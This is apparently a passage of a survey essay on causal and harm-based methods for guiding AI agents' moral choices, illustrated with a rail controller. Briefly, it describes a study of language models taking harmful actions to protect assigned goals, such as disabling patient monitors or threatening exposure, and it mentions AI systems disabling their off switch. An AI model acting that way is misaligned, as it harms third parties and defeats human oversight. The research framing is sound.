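The closeness problem also returns. If the designer gives the worker's death in Block its own variable and marks only that variable as delicate, the collision still stops the wagon, but the death no longer counts toward the score, and Block gets a perfect 0.

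### How the training works and what it achieved

The training has four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the environment and mark the delicate variables.
2. Forecast how those variables would develop under some default behaviour.
3. In a simulation, work out the reward each action would earn if the forecast values replaced the real ones.
4. Train the agent to maximise that reward with a standard learning algorithm.

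Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of forecast. The most principled simulates what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who can't do that could use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself, or assume that it stays as it is now. The forecast must not depend on the action being assessed, or the incentive comes back. The third step needs a simulation because experiments can't measure these effects over more than one time step without further assumptions.

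The first test of the method was a toy problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After doing so, it took the short path. They often consider this desirable, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having planned it. But the agent has no reason to pull the person out, since the person's position affects its score only by blocking the path.

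The second experiment used a simulated recommender system from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and users became more interested in the topics they were shown. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service. All three forecasts slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent extra training time.

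The users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see, and accurate recommendations show them the same topics more often. The method removed the incentive as intended, but in this environment that wasn't enough to stop the drift.

### Penalising harm

The siding worker's complaint about Divert would be that he is worse off than if the controller had done nothing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this kind of complaint into a number. They compare how well off a person is after an action with how well off that person would have been under a default action. If *a* is the action, *y* its outcome and *U* the person's welfare, the harm is

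*h*(*a*, *y*) = sum over *y*\* of Pr(the default would have led to *y*\*, given *a* and *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*)).

The "max" means only losses count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two welfare terms swapped, and an action's expected advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected welfare will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make the agent more reluctant to make this trade, Richens and colleagues have it maximise *U* − *wh*, where *w* is the weight on harm.

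Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, but they say that doctors favour treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because anyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

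The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to who would recover untreated. If every allergic patient would have recovered untreated, the harm would be 0.2. If they would all have died without treatment, it would be 0. The survival rates are the same in all three cases, so an objective that depends only on actions and their results can't distinguish them. Richens and colleagues use this to prove that, under mild assumptions, any such objective favours needlessly harmful actions in some environments, even if the agent retrains there.

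The same fact makes harm difficult to measure. Nobody can observe one patient both with and without a treatment, so calculating harm requires a causal model of how individuals would respond. Without one, a designer can at best use an upper limit on the harm. Based on the survival rates alone, that limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so it doesn't help the designer choose between them.

Penalising harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a very uncertain return averaging $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variation in the return, however cautious it is, never chooses the clever trade and may cancel the investment. It treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant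 that penalises harm compares each option with leaving the investment alone. It makes the clever trade if its weight on harm is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trials. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when they ignored harm and 17.3 mg when they gave harm a weight of 100. By accepting a 2 percent smaller average improvement in symptoms, they could cut the expected harm by 90 percent. These results come from a fitted model, not from patients who took the lower dose, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug, which the trials couldn't observe.

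### Harm to several people

Richens and colleagues define harm to one person, so we have to apply their definition to each worker separately. If we added up everyone's welfare first, Divert would count as harming nobody, because total deaths fall from five to one. Divert and Block each kill one worker who would have lived under Wait, so each has a loss of 1 + *w*. Brake leaves nobody worse off than Wait does, even if it fails, so its loss stays at 1.5. Brake ranks above Divert once *w* exceeds 0.5, and even Wait ranks above Divert once *w* exceeds 4.

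The penalty protects the siding worker, but it can't distinguish Divert from Block. Richens and colleagues note that a designer could combine path-specific objectives with a harm penalty. The table shows each method's results for the controller, with Wait as the default and *w* = 2. The last column is the path-specific score, with both lone workers treated as delicate state, minus 2 for each person harmed.

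| Plan | Path-specific objective | Harm penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Divert | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Block | −5 | −3 | −7 |
| Brake | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The combination ranks the plans in the same order as the constraint theory from earlier, with Brake first and Block last. The order depends on the weight *w*, since Divert would rank above Brake if *w* were below 1.5.

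Adding up harms is open to dispute. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alastair Norcross about moderate headaches. If each headache counts as a fixed amount of harm, enough headaches add up to more harm than a premature death, a conclusion many people reject. The controller avoids this problem because every harm in the example is a death, but a controller on a real railway would also have to weigh injuries and delays.

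For agents that make a series of choices, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the weighted harm from the reward at every step. Their formula compares the reward after the agent's action with the reward the default action would have brought at the same step. This can miss delayed harm. Suppose the controller switches the points and the wagon reaches the siding three steps later. Nobody is worse off at the moment of switching. When the worker dies, the controller can no longer save him, so the default action at that step would have made no difference. The designer would have to subtract the harm of the death as soon as it became unavoidable, or compare whole histories.

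### Compared with what?

Everything so far has used Wait as the baseline. If the railway's rules required the controller to divert runaway wagons, Divert might be a better baseline. Divert would then count as harming nobody and have a cost of 1. Brake would have a cost of 1.5 + 1.5*w*, because the five would be safe under the baseline but have a 0.3 chance of dying under Brake. Divert would have the lower cost at every weight, although the plans and their results haven't changed.

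Path-specific objectives also depend on the baseline, but differently. Using Divert as the default subtracts 1 from every plan's score and doesn't change their order. But if the default were Block, the collision would already have stopped the wagon in the calculation, and all four plans would score −1.

Doing nothing isn't always the natural baseline. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, she hasn't harmed him, even though he would have liked them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them does harm him. Richens and colleagues therefore treat the default as part of the question, as in a medical trial, where they note that "Is this treatment effective?" has no answer until someone says whether the alternative is a placebo or another drug. This is a reasonable account of the word "harm", but it doesn't tell a designer which comparison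 should guide the controller. To choose one, the designer must decide what each worker is entitled to expect, which is a moral question.

Sometimes the designer must also choose which routes to include. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. In both cases Alice does something bad to Bob and prevents something worse. Richens and colleagues show that the two cases have the same causal model, yet people tend to say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. The researchers match these judgements by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and including it in the shooting. A causal model alone therefore can't determine whether someone was harmed, because the modeller has to know which effects matter morally.

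### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to this freedom to choose routes because it lets a modeller tailor the result. They also object to default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, which causes a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the drug counts as doing no harm, because the doctor did what the default required. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default here is no treatment, and that a default is only a point of comparison, not a claim about what the doctor ought to do.

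Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of welfare. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, is an actual cause of that outcome instead of a better one.

They use a version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause, so diverting the first wagon harms the siding worker even if a second wagon would have killed him anyway.

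In the main example, Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and he would need 10 seconds to take over. His car steers into a fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, steering into the fence harms him, but it doesn't "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both crashes. If we add this option to the model and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle who is right.

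If the controller's default is that every worker stays alive, Divert and Block each harm one worker. Wait and a failed Brake each harm all five, because they would have lived if the controller had diverted. Only a Brake that works harms nobody. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish harming people from failing to save them, unless the designer sets a lower default for the five because the wagon was already heading for them.

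Richens and colleagues answer with a case in which the definition implies harm where there seems to be none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, which the officer could not have prevented. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

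Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation, since a program may have to check every alternative action and every set of variables it could hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough for this. Richens and colleagues answer that the definition cannot be applied even to their simple drug model, in which the dose can take any value in a range. The default action is the more practical choice for training an agent, because the program would have to repeat the check many times. The default level seems at least as good for deciding afterwards whether a particular crash harmed Bob.

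### Rewards that depend on what the agent caused

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, by Tue Herlau, describes a way to train an agent with a test of actual causation while avoiding some of this burden. In its example, the agent, Albert, is camping in a dry forest. A safe campsite earns him 10 points. An unsafe one is easier to reach and earns 20, but camping there sets the forest on fire. He loses 100 points if the forest burns, and a pyromaniac will burn it down whatever he does. His total is therefore −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, so an ordinary learning agent chooses the unsafe site and starts the fire.

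Herlau charges the agent for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame. When the forest burns, the program uses a causal model to find every actual cause of the fire. It then gives each cause a blame factor,

blame = 1 − (expected time until the event, given the agent's action) / (longest time the agent could have delayed it).

If an action brings an event forward from 100 steps away to 1, the blame factor is 0.99. The agent's penalty is 100 points multiplied by the largest blame factor among the causes. Herlau uses time because probability would be misleading here. Albert can make sure that the pyromaniac never starts a fire by burning the forest first, so a measure based on probability would make the pyromaniac's behaviour look as if it were under Albert's control.

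The agent has to learn these times from experience, along with its policy. In the experiment, it gave its own unsafe campfire a blame factor of 0.989 and the pyromaniac's fire 0.002. It learned to camp safely, averaging about −90 on the original scale, compared with −80 for the ordinary agent. When actions didn't always take effect, the blame factor for the campfire fell to 0.741, but the agent still camped safely. This shows that Herlau's method works as intended on a problem written to illustrate it. A larger problem would be a harder test, because the agent would have to estimate the timing of many possible causes.

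The controller faces Albert's situation when a second wagon is certain to kill the siding worker. A reward that only counts deaths gives the controller no reason to keep its own wagon out of the siding. Herlau's reward gives it one, because the controller is to blame for the death only if its own wagon helps to cause it. But the method doesn't distinguish ordinary Divert from Block, since in both cases the controller's own action causes one death, at a time the controller chooses. It is also unclear how to apply the blame factor to Wait, because the factor measures how soon an event happens, and not switching the points doesn't happen at any particular time.

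### Filtering a learned policy

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict which actions the agent may choose. The 2025 work on reason-based moral decision-making in reinforcement learning, the source of the quick and slow rescue example, takes this approach. The agent learns its task in the usual way. Separately, it learns from feedback on particular cases which facts are reasons for which obligations, and which reasons take priority. When it acts, it works out its obligations and chooses only among actions that conform to them.

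If the controller had learned that a worker's presence in the cart is a reason not to push it, and that this reason outweighs the reason to save the five, the filter would remove Block however much reward it would bring. The controller could also cite this reason if asked to explain its choice. But to apply a rule against using a death as a means, the filter would need something like the causal tests in the previous section. The ordinary reward would still determine the choice between Divert and Brake.

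### What each method needs to know

None of these methods lets an agent discover for itself which routes are wrong. For each method, the table lists what the designer has to provide and how the method then ranks ordinary Divert and Block. Wait is the default where a method needs one.

| Method | What the designer must provide | Divert and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A causal diagram, a list of delicate variables, a default and a simulator | Divert higher |
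| Harm penalty | A causal model of how each person would fare under each action, a measure of welfare, a default and a weight on harm | Tied |
| Reward based on actual causation | A causal model, a rule linking the agent's states to its variables, and a penalty for each bad outcome | Tied |
| Reason-based filter | The morally relevant facts and feedback on cases | Depends on the reasons learned |

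A designer can plausibly supply all this for a railway with five variables. Supplying it for beliefs or preferences is much harder, because nobody can observe them directly. Farquhar and colleagues list this as an obstacle to their method, along with the difficulty of dividing the real world into variables.

A learned agent's causal model may also differ from its designer's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives two definitions of harm, one counterfactual and one based on causation, both relative to the agent's internal model. By these definitions, a controller that wrongly believed the siding was empty would expect no harm from Divert, so training it to minimise expected harm would not protect the man standing there.

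### Agents that act through language

Language-model agents, which act by writing text and using software tools, raise a further problem. To ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, we need a list of things it could have done. The rail controller has four plans, but a language model can produce any string of text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that the usual method, which works on tokens (the small units of text a model produces), is often inadequate for such agents. Changing a word in "signal the brake now" might produce a different sentence that describes the same action.

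Pona and colleagues instead compare high-level features of an action, chosen according to what the user cares about. They tested this on text-based games and text generation. For the controller, the feature might be whether a message sends a wagon towards somebody. This would give the harm formula something to compare, but the designer would have to choose the features, much as the modeller of the railway had to choose the variables.

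An agent trained to avoid harmful routes would also have to recognise one that nobody has labelled. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a way to test this by making a model's assigned goal conflict with avoiding one of 18 harms, such as disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour or threatening to reveal someone's embarrassing mistake. In one version, where the model uses tools over several turns, the prompt states the harm. In another, the prompt gives only the facts, and the model has to work out the harm. Suppose a controller refused to push the cart only when told that a worker was inside and would die. It would pass the first test and fail the second.

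## What makes the comparison hard in practice?

The rail controller chooses among four plans using a causal model that its designer drew by hand, and each plan's effects are over within minutes. An agent that ran a whole rail yard for a day would have none of these advantages. It would face more plans than any computer could compare, the plans' effects would continue long after the day ended, and it would often have to act despite a small chance of doing something forbidden.

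### Too many plans

An agent that can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. This count leaves out plans that react to events. If the agent sees one of two results after each step and can base each action on all the results so far, the number of plans rises to 10 to the power of 1,048,575. Checking even one long plan against some of the principles discussed earlier can also take a very long time.

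Planning programs therefore search only part of the space. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes a popular method, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures in repeated rounds. In each round, the program follows the tree to a point it hasn't explored and adds an action there. It estimates the value of the result by playing out the rest with a simple rule, then updates the averages for the actions that led there. To choose which branch to follow, it commonly scores each action by

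average value so far + *C* × √(ln(visits to the state) / visits to the action),

where *C* is a constant, typically √2 if values lie between 0 and 1. The second term favours neglected actions. If the program has tried one action 50 times with an average of 0.6 and another twice with an average of 0.4, their scores are about 1.0 and 2.4, so it tries the second again.

When there are too many actions to try each one, the program can start with a few and add more as it goes. One version adds an action only if the number already in the tree is no higher than *N*^α, where *N* is the number of visits and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the program has tried about ten actions after 100 visits. If there are 1,000 actions, about 990 still have no score, and the morally best one may be among them. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If a program plays out a plan 100 times, it has a 99 percent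 chance of missing an accident that happens once in 10,000 tries.

Pruning saves more time by dropping whole branches of the tree. *Bounded Morality* (2026) treats moral rules as a form of pruning. Any plan that breaks a rule scores minus infinity, so the planner doesn't have to consider it further. If a rule excludes three of the ten actions at every step, 7²⁰ sequences remain, and the same computer could evaluate them in two and a half years.

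This pruning is safe if the moral ordering treats the rule as absolute. The constraint theory from earlier doesn't, because it only adds a penalty of 10 for killing someone as a means. Suppose the designer saves time by having the planner drop every plan that pushes an occupied cart. With five people on the line, this doesn't change the choice, since Block scores −11 and Wait scores −5. But with twenty people on the line and the points and brake out of order, Wait scores −20, and the planner drops Block even though the designer's own theory ranks it best.

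People make similar mistakes. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had volunteers plan sequences of moves that brought gains and losses. Each move was a choice between two buttons, and a sequence could have two to eight moves (*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*), which gives 4 to 256 possible sequences. The volunteers stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss, even when this was a very bad strategy. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated this result and found no difference between depressed and healthy participants.

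A controller with this habit could miss a plan that saves everyone. Suppose it has time for two actions. It could swing a crane across the line, breaking the operator's leg, and then lower a load that stops the wagon. Nobody would die. But if the controller stops evaluating at the broken leg and assumes it would do nothing more, it expects a broken leg and five deaths. It then chooses Divert, which kills a man.

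A better approach is to plan in large steps first. If the agent chooses among ten routines that each take five steps, a twenty-step plan has only 10⁴ versions, and the agent can fill in the details of the most promising ones. But a routine such as "stop the wagon with a cart" doesn't specify whether anyone is in the cart, so it has no definite causal route to rank. If the agent judges each routine by its worst version, it may discard a good plan because a bad version exists. Judging each routine by its best version avoids this, if the agent never underestimates how good that version is, but leaves many more plans to fill in.

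Kolker and colleagues' planner also drops dominated partial plans, which is safe if the state records everything relevant to its moral theories, including old promises. Even so, the search may not finish before a wagon arrives in ten seconds, and the controller must then act on the best plan it has found, without knowing how much better the unexamined plans might have been.

### Where does the path end?

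The effects of a plan continue indefinitely, but a program has to stop predicting them at some point. In *Bounded Morality*, a plan's score is the sum of *γ*^*t* × *U*(state at time *t*) from time 0 to a horizon *H*. Anything that happens after *H* doesn't affect the score, and if *γ* is below 1, later states get less weight than earlier ones.

Suppose a diverted wagon would also crack a buried chemical tank, which would poison a well and kill two people thirty years later. The ranking of Divert and Brake then depends on how the designer treats late deaths.

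| Treatment of later deaths | Divert | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything after ten years | 1 | 1.5 |
| Count every death equally | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reduce the weight of a death by 3 percent a year | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| Reduce the weight of a death by 5 percent a year | 1.43 | 1.5 |

Lower figures are better, so Divert ranks higher in the first and last rows, and Brake ranks higher in the other two. Each row includes a moral claim about the two people at the well. A designer who gives later deaths less weight because predictions become less reliable should account for that uncertainty in the probability that the tank will leak. Any further discount implies that a death matters less because it comes later.

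A longer horizon includes effects that nobody can predict. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary actions also affect who will exist, because a short delay can change when a child is conceived and so which child is born, and that child goes on to affect others. Stopping a wagon delays trains, so the controller's choice will probably change who is alive in a few centuries, and these effects could easily outweigh five deaths today.

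Lenman uses this to argue against consequentialism. One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, because we have no more reason to expect a future Hitler from one plan than from another. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies assigning equal probabilities. He adds that even if it did, the effects we can foresee would be a very weak reason for choosing a plan, just as sparing a dog a broken leg would be a very weak reason for choosing one plan for the D-Day landings over another.

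Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). When you help someone across the road, for every story in which helping leads to a disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves thinks we can reasonably treat these possibilities as balanced and decide by the foreseeable effects. This seems right for the descendants of the controller's workers. The weakness of the reason also matters less than Lenman suggests, since a weak reason can settle a choice when there is no opposing reason.

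Other cases aren't so balanced, and Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Malaria nets save children, but they may also change the size of a population, which could have good or bad effects. There are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A railway deciding whether all its controllers should divert wagons has a similar problem. If they do, workers might keep out of sidings, which would save lives, or managers might spend less on brakes because diversion seems good enough.

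A range of estimates can represent this doubt. Suppose reasonable estimates of Divert's later effects range from two deaths prevented to three deaths caused per use, and Brake has no later effects. Divert's total is then between −1 and 4, a range that includes Brake's 1.5. If one plan ranks above another only when every reasonable estimate agrees, neither Brake nor Divert ranks above the other. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that a rule of this kind would undermine many rankings that people now use to choose between charities. A controller that followed such a rule might be left with almost no rankings of its plans.

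Ranking plans by their routes doesn't avoid the problem, and it may make it worse. Suppose signalling the brake delays traffic, which leads to ten road deaths over the next century and prevents ten others. The constraint theory adds a penalty of 2 for each person the controller kills as a side effect and gives no credit for the deaths it prevents. If the ten deaths count as killings, Brake's score drops from −1.5 to −21.5, far below Wait's −5. William MacAskill and Mogensen develop this objection in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), which concludes that ordinary constraints against causing harm imply that we should do as little as possible. A designer could exempt deaths that come about through other people's later choices, but would then have to explain why the exemption shouldn't cover someone who sells a gun to a known murderer.

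The most practical answer comes from David Thorstad and Mogensen's *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), which argues that a simple decision procedure can be rational even if it ignores most long-term effects, because limited agents often decide well that way. The controller could then follow each effect for as long as it can predict better than by guessing, instead of stopping at a fixed date. It would count the leaking tank, which is predictable, and ignore the workers' descendants. This procedure doesn't help with the railway's general policy, where the later effects are partly predictable and some favor the policy while others count against it.

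### Which causal model is the right one?

Whether a death counts as a means can depend on which of two causal models is used, even when both predict exactly the same events. The closeness problem in Block is an example. The worker's death counts as a means if it shares the variable *C* with the collision, but not if it has its own variable *K*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result for the trolley on a loop. If hitting the man and his death have separate variables, someone who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. They suggest that the single variable suits someone who can't imagine the collision without the death. This may describe that person's mind fairly, but it would be odd if the controller could improve its conduct by becoming able to imagine the two separately.

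In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that there isn't always a single correct set of variables for a model, but they offer ways to defend or criticise a choice. One is that values of different variables shouldn't be logically connected. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't be separate variables, because an intervention that made the second true and the first false would be meaningless. By this standard, *C* and *K* can be separate, since someone could survive being hit by a wagon.

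Another guideline is to keep adding variables until the verdict stops changing. A lawyer's conclusion about the cause of an accident is open to objection if it changes each time someone adds a detail to the model. In Block, separating the death from the collision changes the verdict, but adding further details about the worker's injuries or the wagon's speed doesn't change it back. Both guidelines therefore support the model in which the death isn't a means, and that model gives no grounds for condemning Block for using a death.

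Adding variables to a causal model can change whether one event counts as a cause of another. Halpern (2014) proves in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that the answer can alternate between yes and no forever as variables are added, even if every relation between the old variables stays the same. In a railway example from Halpern and Hitchcock, an engineer sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the two tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has a variable only for the switch, throwing it doesn't cause the train's arrival, because the train would have arrived anyway. If the model also has a variable for whether the right track is blocked, an older version of the Halpern–Pearl definition lets us suppose that it is blocked, although it isn't. The train then arrives only if the engineer throws the switch, so throwing it becomes a cause. The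 proposed solution is to rule out suppositions less normal than what actually happened, such as the blocked track, so that throwing the switch is no longer a cause.

Halpern proves that the endless alternation disappears if it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations, though he admits that this assumption is strong. Under it, the answer for a single event can change only from "yes" to "no". For a combination of events, the answer can go from "no" to "yes" and back, but no further. Relying on normality also creates a problem for a moral ranking because, as Halpern and Hitchcock note, "normal" can refer to moral obligations and social conventions as well as statistics. If the designer uses moral norms to decide what caused a death, the causal model can no longer serve as neutral evidence for the moral verdict.

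Halpern and Pearl concluded in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on its purpose. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) recommends that people discuss each model, ideally with peer review, and give a clear rationale for it. Reviewers could notice that a designer had left out a siding, but they might disagree about whether a crash and a death are one event.

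For Block, the best remedy is to count being hit by a wagon as bad in itself, as well as the death. The collision is a means in both models, so both then forbid the plan. This moves the moral judgement from the choice of variables to the list of bad events, where people can see it and argue about it. The list still has to be written with care. For example, Dennis and Fisher's smart home didn't evacuate people because the lights used electricity.

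Sometimes the designer doesn't know how the world works. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning probabilities to different models, so that the designer can calculate the probability that one event caused another. This suits a factual question, such as whether the siding is connected to the main line. It doesn't help the designer choose between the two models of Block, because they agree about every fact they both describe and no evidence could favour one of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also assume in their calculations that all the models have the same variables.

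A wrong model can also predict the correct number of deaths while misrepresenting how the plan causes them. Suppose the siding loops back to the main line, but the designer's map shows a dead end. The controller correctly predicts that Divert will kill one worker and save five, but the five survive only because the worker's body stops the wagon before it can loop back. The accident record would not show that the worker's death was the means of saving them. To find the mistake, someone would have to send a test wagon into the empty siding.

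Learning the model from data has the same weakness. Suppose that in every recorded collision with an occupied cart, the wagon stopped and the worker died. The equations *F* = 1 − *C* and *F* = 1 − *K* fit these records equally well, although the second implies that the five live only because the worker dies. The data could distinguish the equations only if some worker had survived such a collision. Engineers can crash carts containing dummies to find out what stops a wagon, but many things an agent might affect, such as people's trust in each other, can't be tested this way.

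### Small risks of doing something forbidden

An absolute rule against killing someone as a means has to cover plans that only might do so. If the rule forbids only plans that are certain to kill, the controller may push a cart that is 99 percent likely to have someone in it. If it forbids every plan with any chance of killing, the controller can do almost nothing. A natural compromise is to forbid any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of killing someone as a means.

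Suppose two runaway wagons are heading for two crews of five on separate lines. The controller can stop each wagon by pushing a cart that seems to be loaded with sacks. Each load has a 0.8 percent chance of being a sleeping worker, whose weight would help to stop the wagon. Each push is below the limit, but if the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one push kills somebody is 1 − 0.992² = 0.0159, or about 1.6 percent, which is above it. The rule therefore permits the controller to save either crew but not both.

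Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill people below, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. An absolute rule forbids killing the innocent, but nobody is sure whether the skiers are innocent. If each skier's chance of being innocent is just under the rule's limit, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is over the limit, so you may not shoot both. Since shooting both consists only of firing the two shots, the rule seems to permit and forbid the same conduct.

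Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that the objection depends on adding up risks to different people, which defenders of such rules have independent reasons to refuse to do. They would consider each possible victim separately. Neither possible sleeper faces a risk above 0.8 percent, so the controller may save both crews. If the same worker might be under the sacks both times, his combined risk is above the limit and the second push is forbidden. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but a controller that made 100 such pushes, each endangering a different worker, would have a 55 percent chance of killing somebody without ever breaking the rule.

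Another reply is to apply the limit to everything the agent does, taken together. The first push then uses up most of the allowance, and the agent lets the second crew die only because its wagon came later. A controller in service for years would eventually have to refuse rescues it would have carried out when it was new.

The dispute matters in practice because some people want to give AI systems absolute constraints. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that such constraints would make AI systems safer, whether or not the true morality includes absolute rules. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it might be right, but it is far more likely to have the wrong goals. Suppose we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that such an act would be right and a one-in-a-hundred chance that a fault would make the system want to do it anyway. If the system does want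 to do it, a fault is about 10,000 times more likely than a correct judgement, so a ban would almost always improve its behaviour. A constraint could also stop a system from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, or from disabling its own off switch.

To handle risk, Barrington gives each plan an expected "deontic weight", which measures how seriously the plan can be expected to violate duties. The agent rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, chooses the plan with the lowest rounded weight, and breaks ties by expected value. Suppose one killing has a weight of 1 and *n* is 0.02. A single push has an expected weight of 0.008, which rounds to zero, and two pushes have 0.016, which rounds to 0.02. Block has a weight of 1, so the controller rejects it if any plan without a violation is available, however many people would die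 as a result.

Rounding the expected weight has advantages over a simple limit on probability. A 0.8 percent chance of killing ten people has a weight of 0.08, so the agent treats it as a violation, whereas a 1 percent limit would allow it. Rounding also gives sensible answers when every plan breaks the rule. If one plan has a 30 percent chance of killing someone and another has a 30.1 percent chance, both weights round to 0.30, and the agent can choose the plan that does more good. Under a rule that always required the smaller risk, the agent would give up any benefit to reduce the risk by that tenth of a percentage point. Tiny differences still matter at the rounding boundaries, since 0.309 rounds to 0.30 and 0.311 to 0.32.

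Barrington's method doesn't by itself solve the problem of the two carts. An agent that evaluates each push separately rounds both risks to zero, and a designer could split even a certain killing into many small risks. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. This brings back the difficulty with allowances, because the second crew again has a worse chance of rescue than the first.

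The method can also give an agent a reason to remain ignorant. Suppose the controller has time to look under the sacks and no other way to stop the wagon. If it looks and finds a worker, it isn't permitted to push the cart, and five people die. Looking therefore leads to 0.008 × 5 = 0.04 expected deaths, while pushing without looking leads to 0.008. Both options have a rounded weight of zero, so the controller chooses the one with fewer expected deaths and doesn't look. This happens because of a feature that Barrington acknowledges in a similar case. Ronnie is aiming a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing would kill her but save many others. Otherwise, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows either that the loaded chamber is in place or that it isn't, yet under the theory he should fire if he doesn't know.

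Decision theorists usually consider this pattern irrational. Barrington replies that an absolutist doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes, so missing a better outcome isn't a failure by the absolutist's standards. That may show Ronnie is rational, but few railways would want a controller that preferred not to check whether a cart was occupied. The designer could add a duty to check, but that duty would need a limit because no controller can check everything.

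Training such an agent also means departing from ordinary rewards. In one of Barrington's examples, a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient. The trainer would have to punish the system for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The trainer could instead train two modules, one that proposes actions and one that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. Either way, the constraint has to cover everything the designer wants to prohibit. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves.

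### One choice or thousands?

The number of risks to consider together also depends on whose decision it is. Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes artificial agents as "moral proxies" that decide on behalf of people. A controller might stand in for the signaller who would otherwise have made this one choice, or for the designer or regulator whose choice governs thousands of controllers. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of which of these people the controller should represent.

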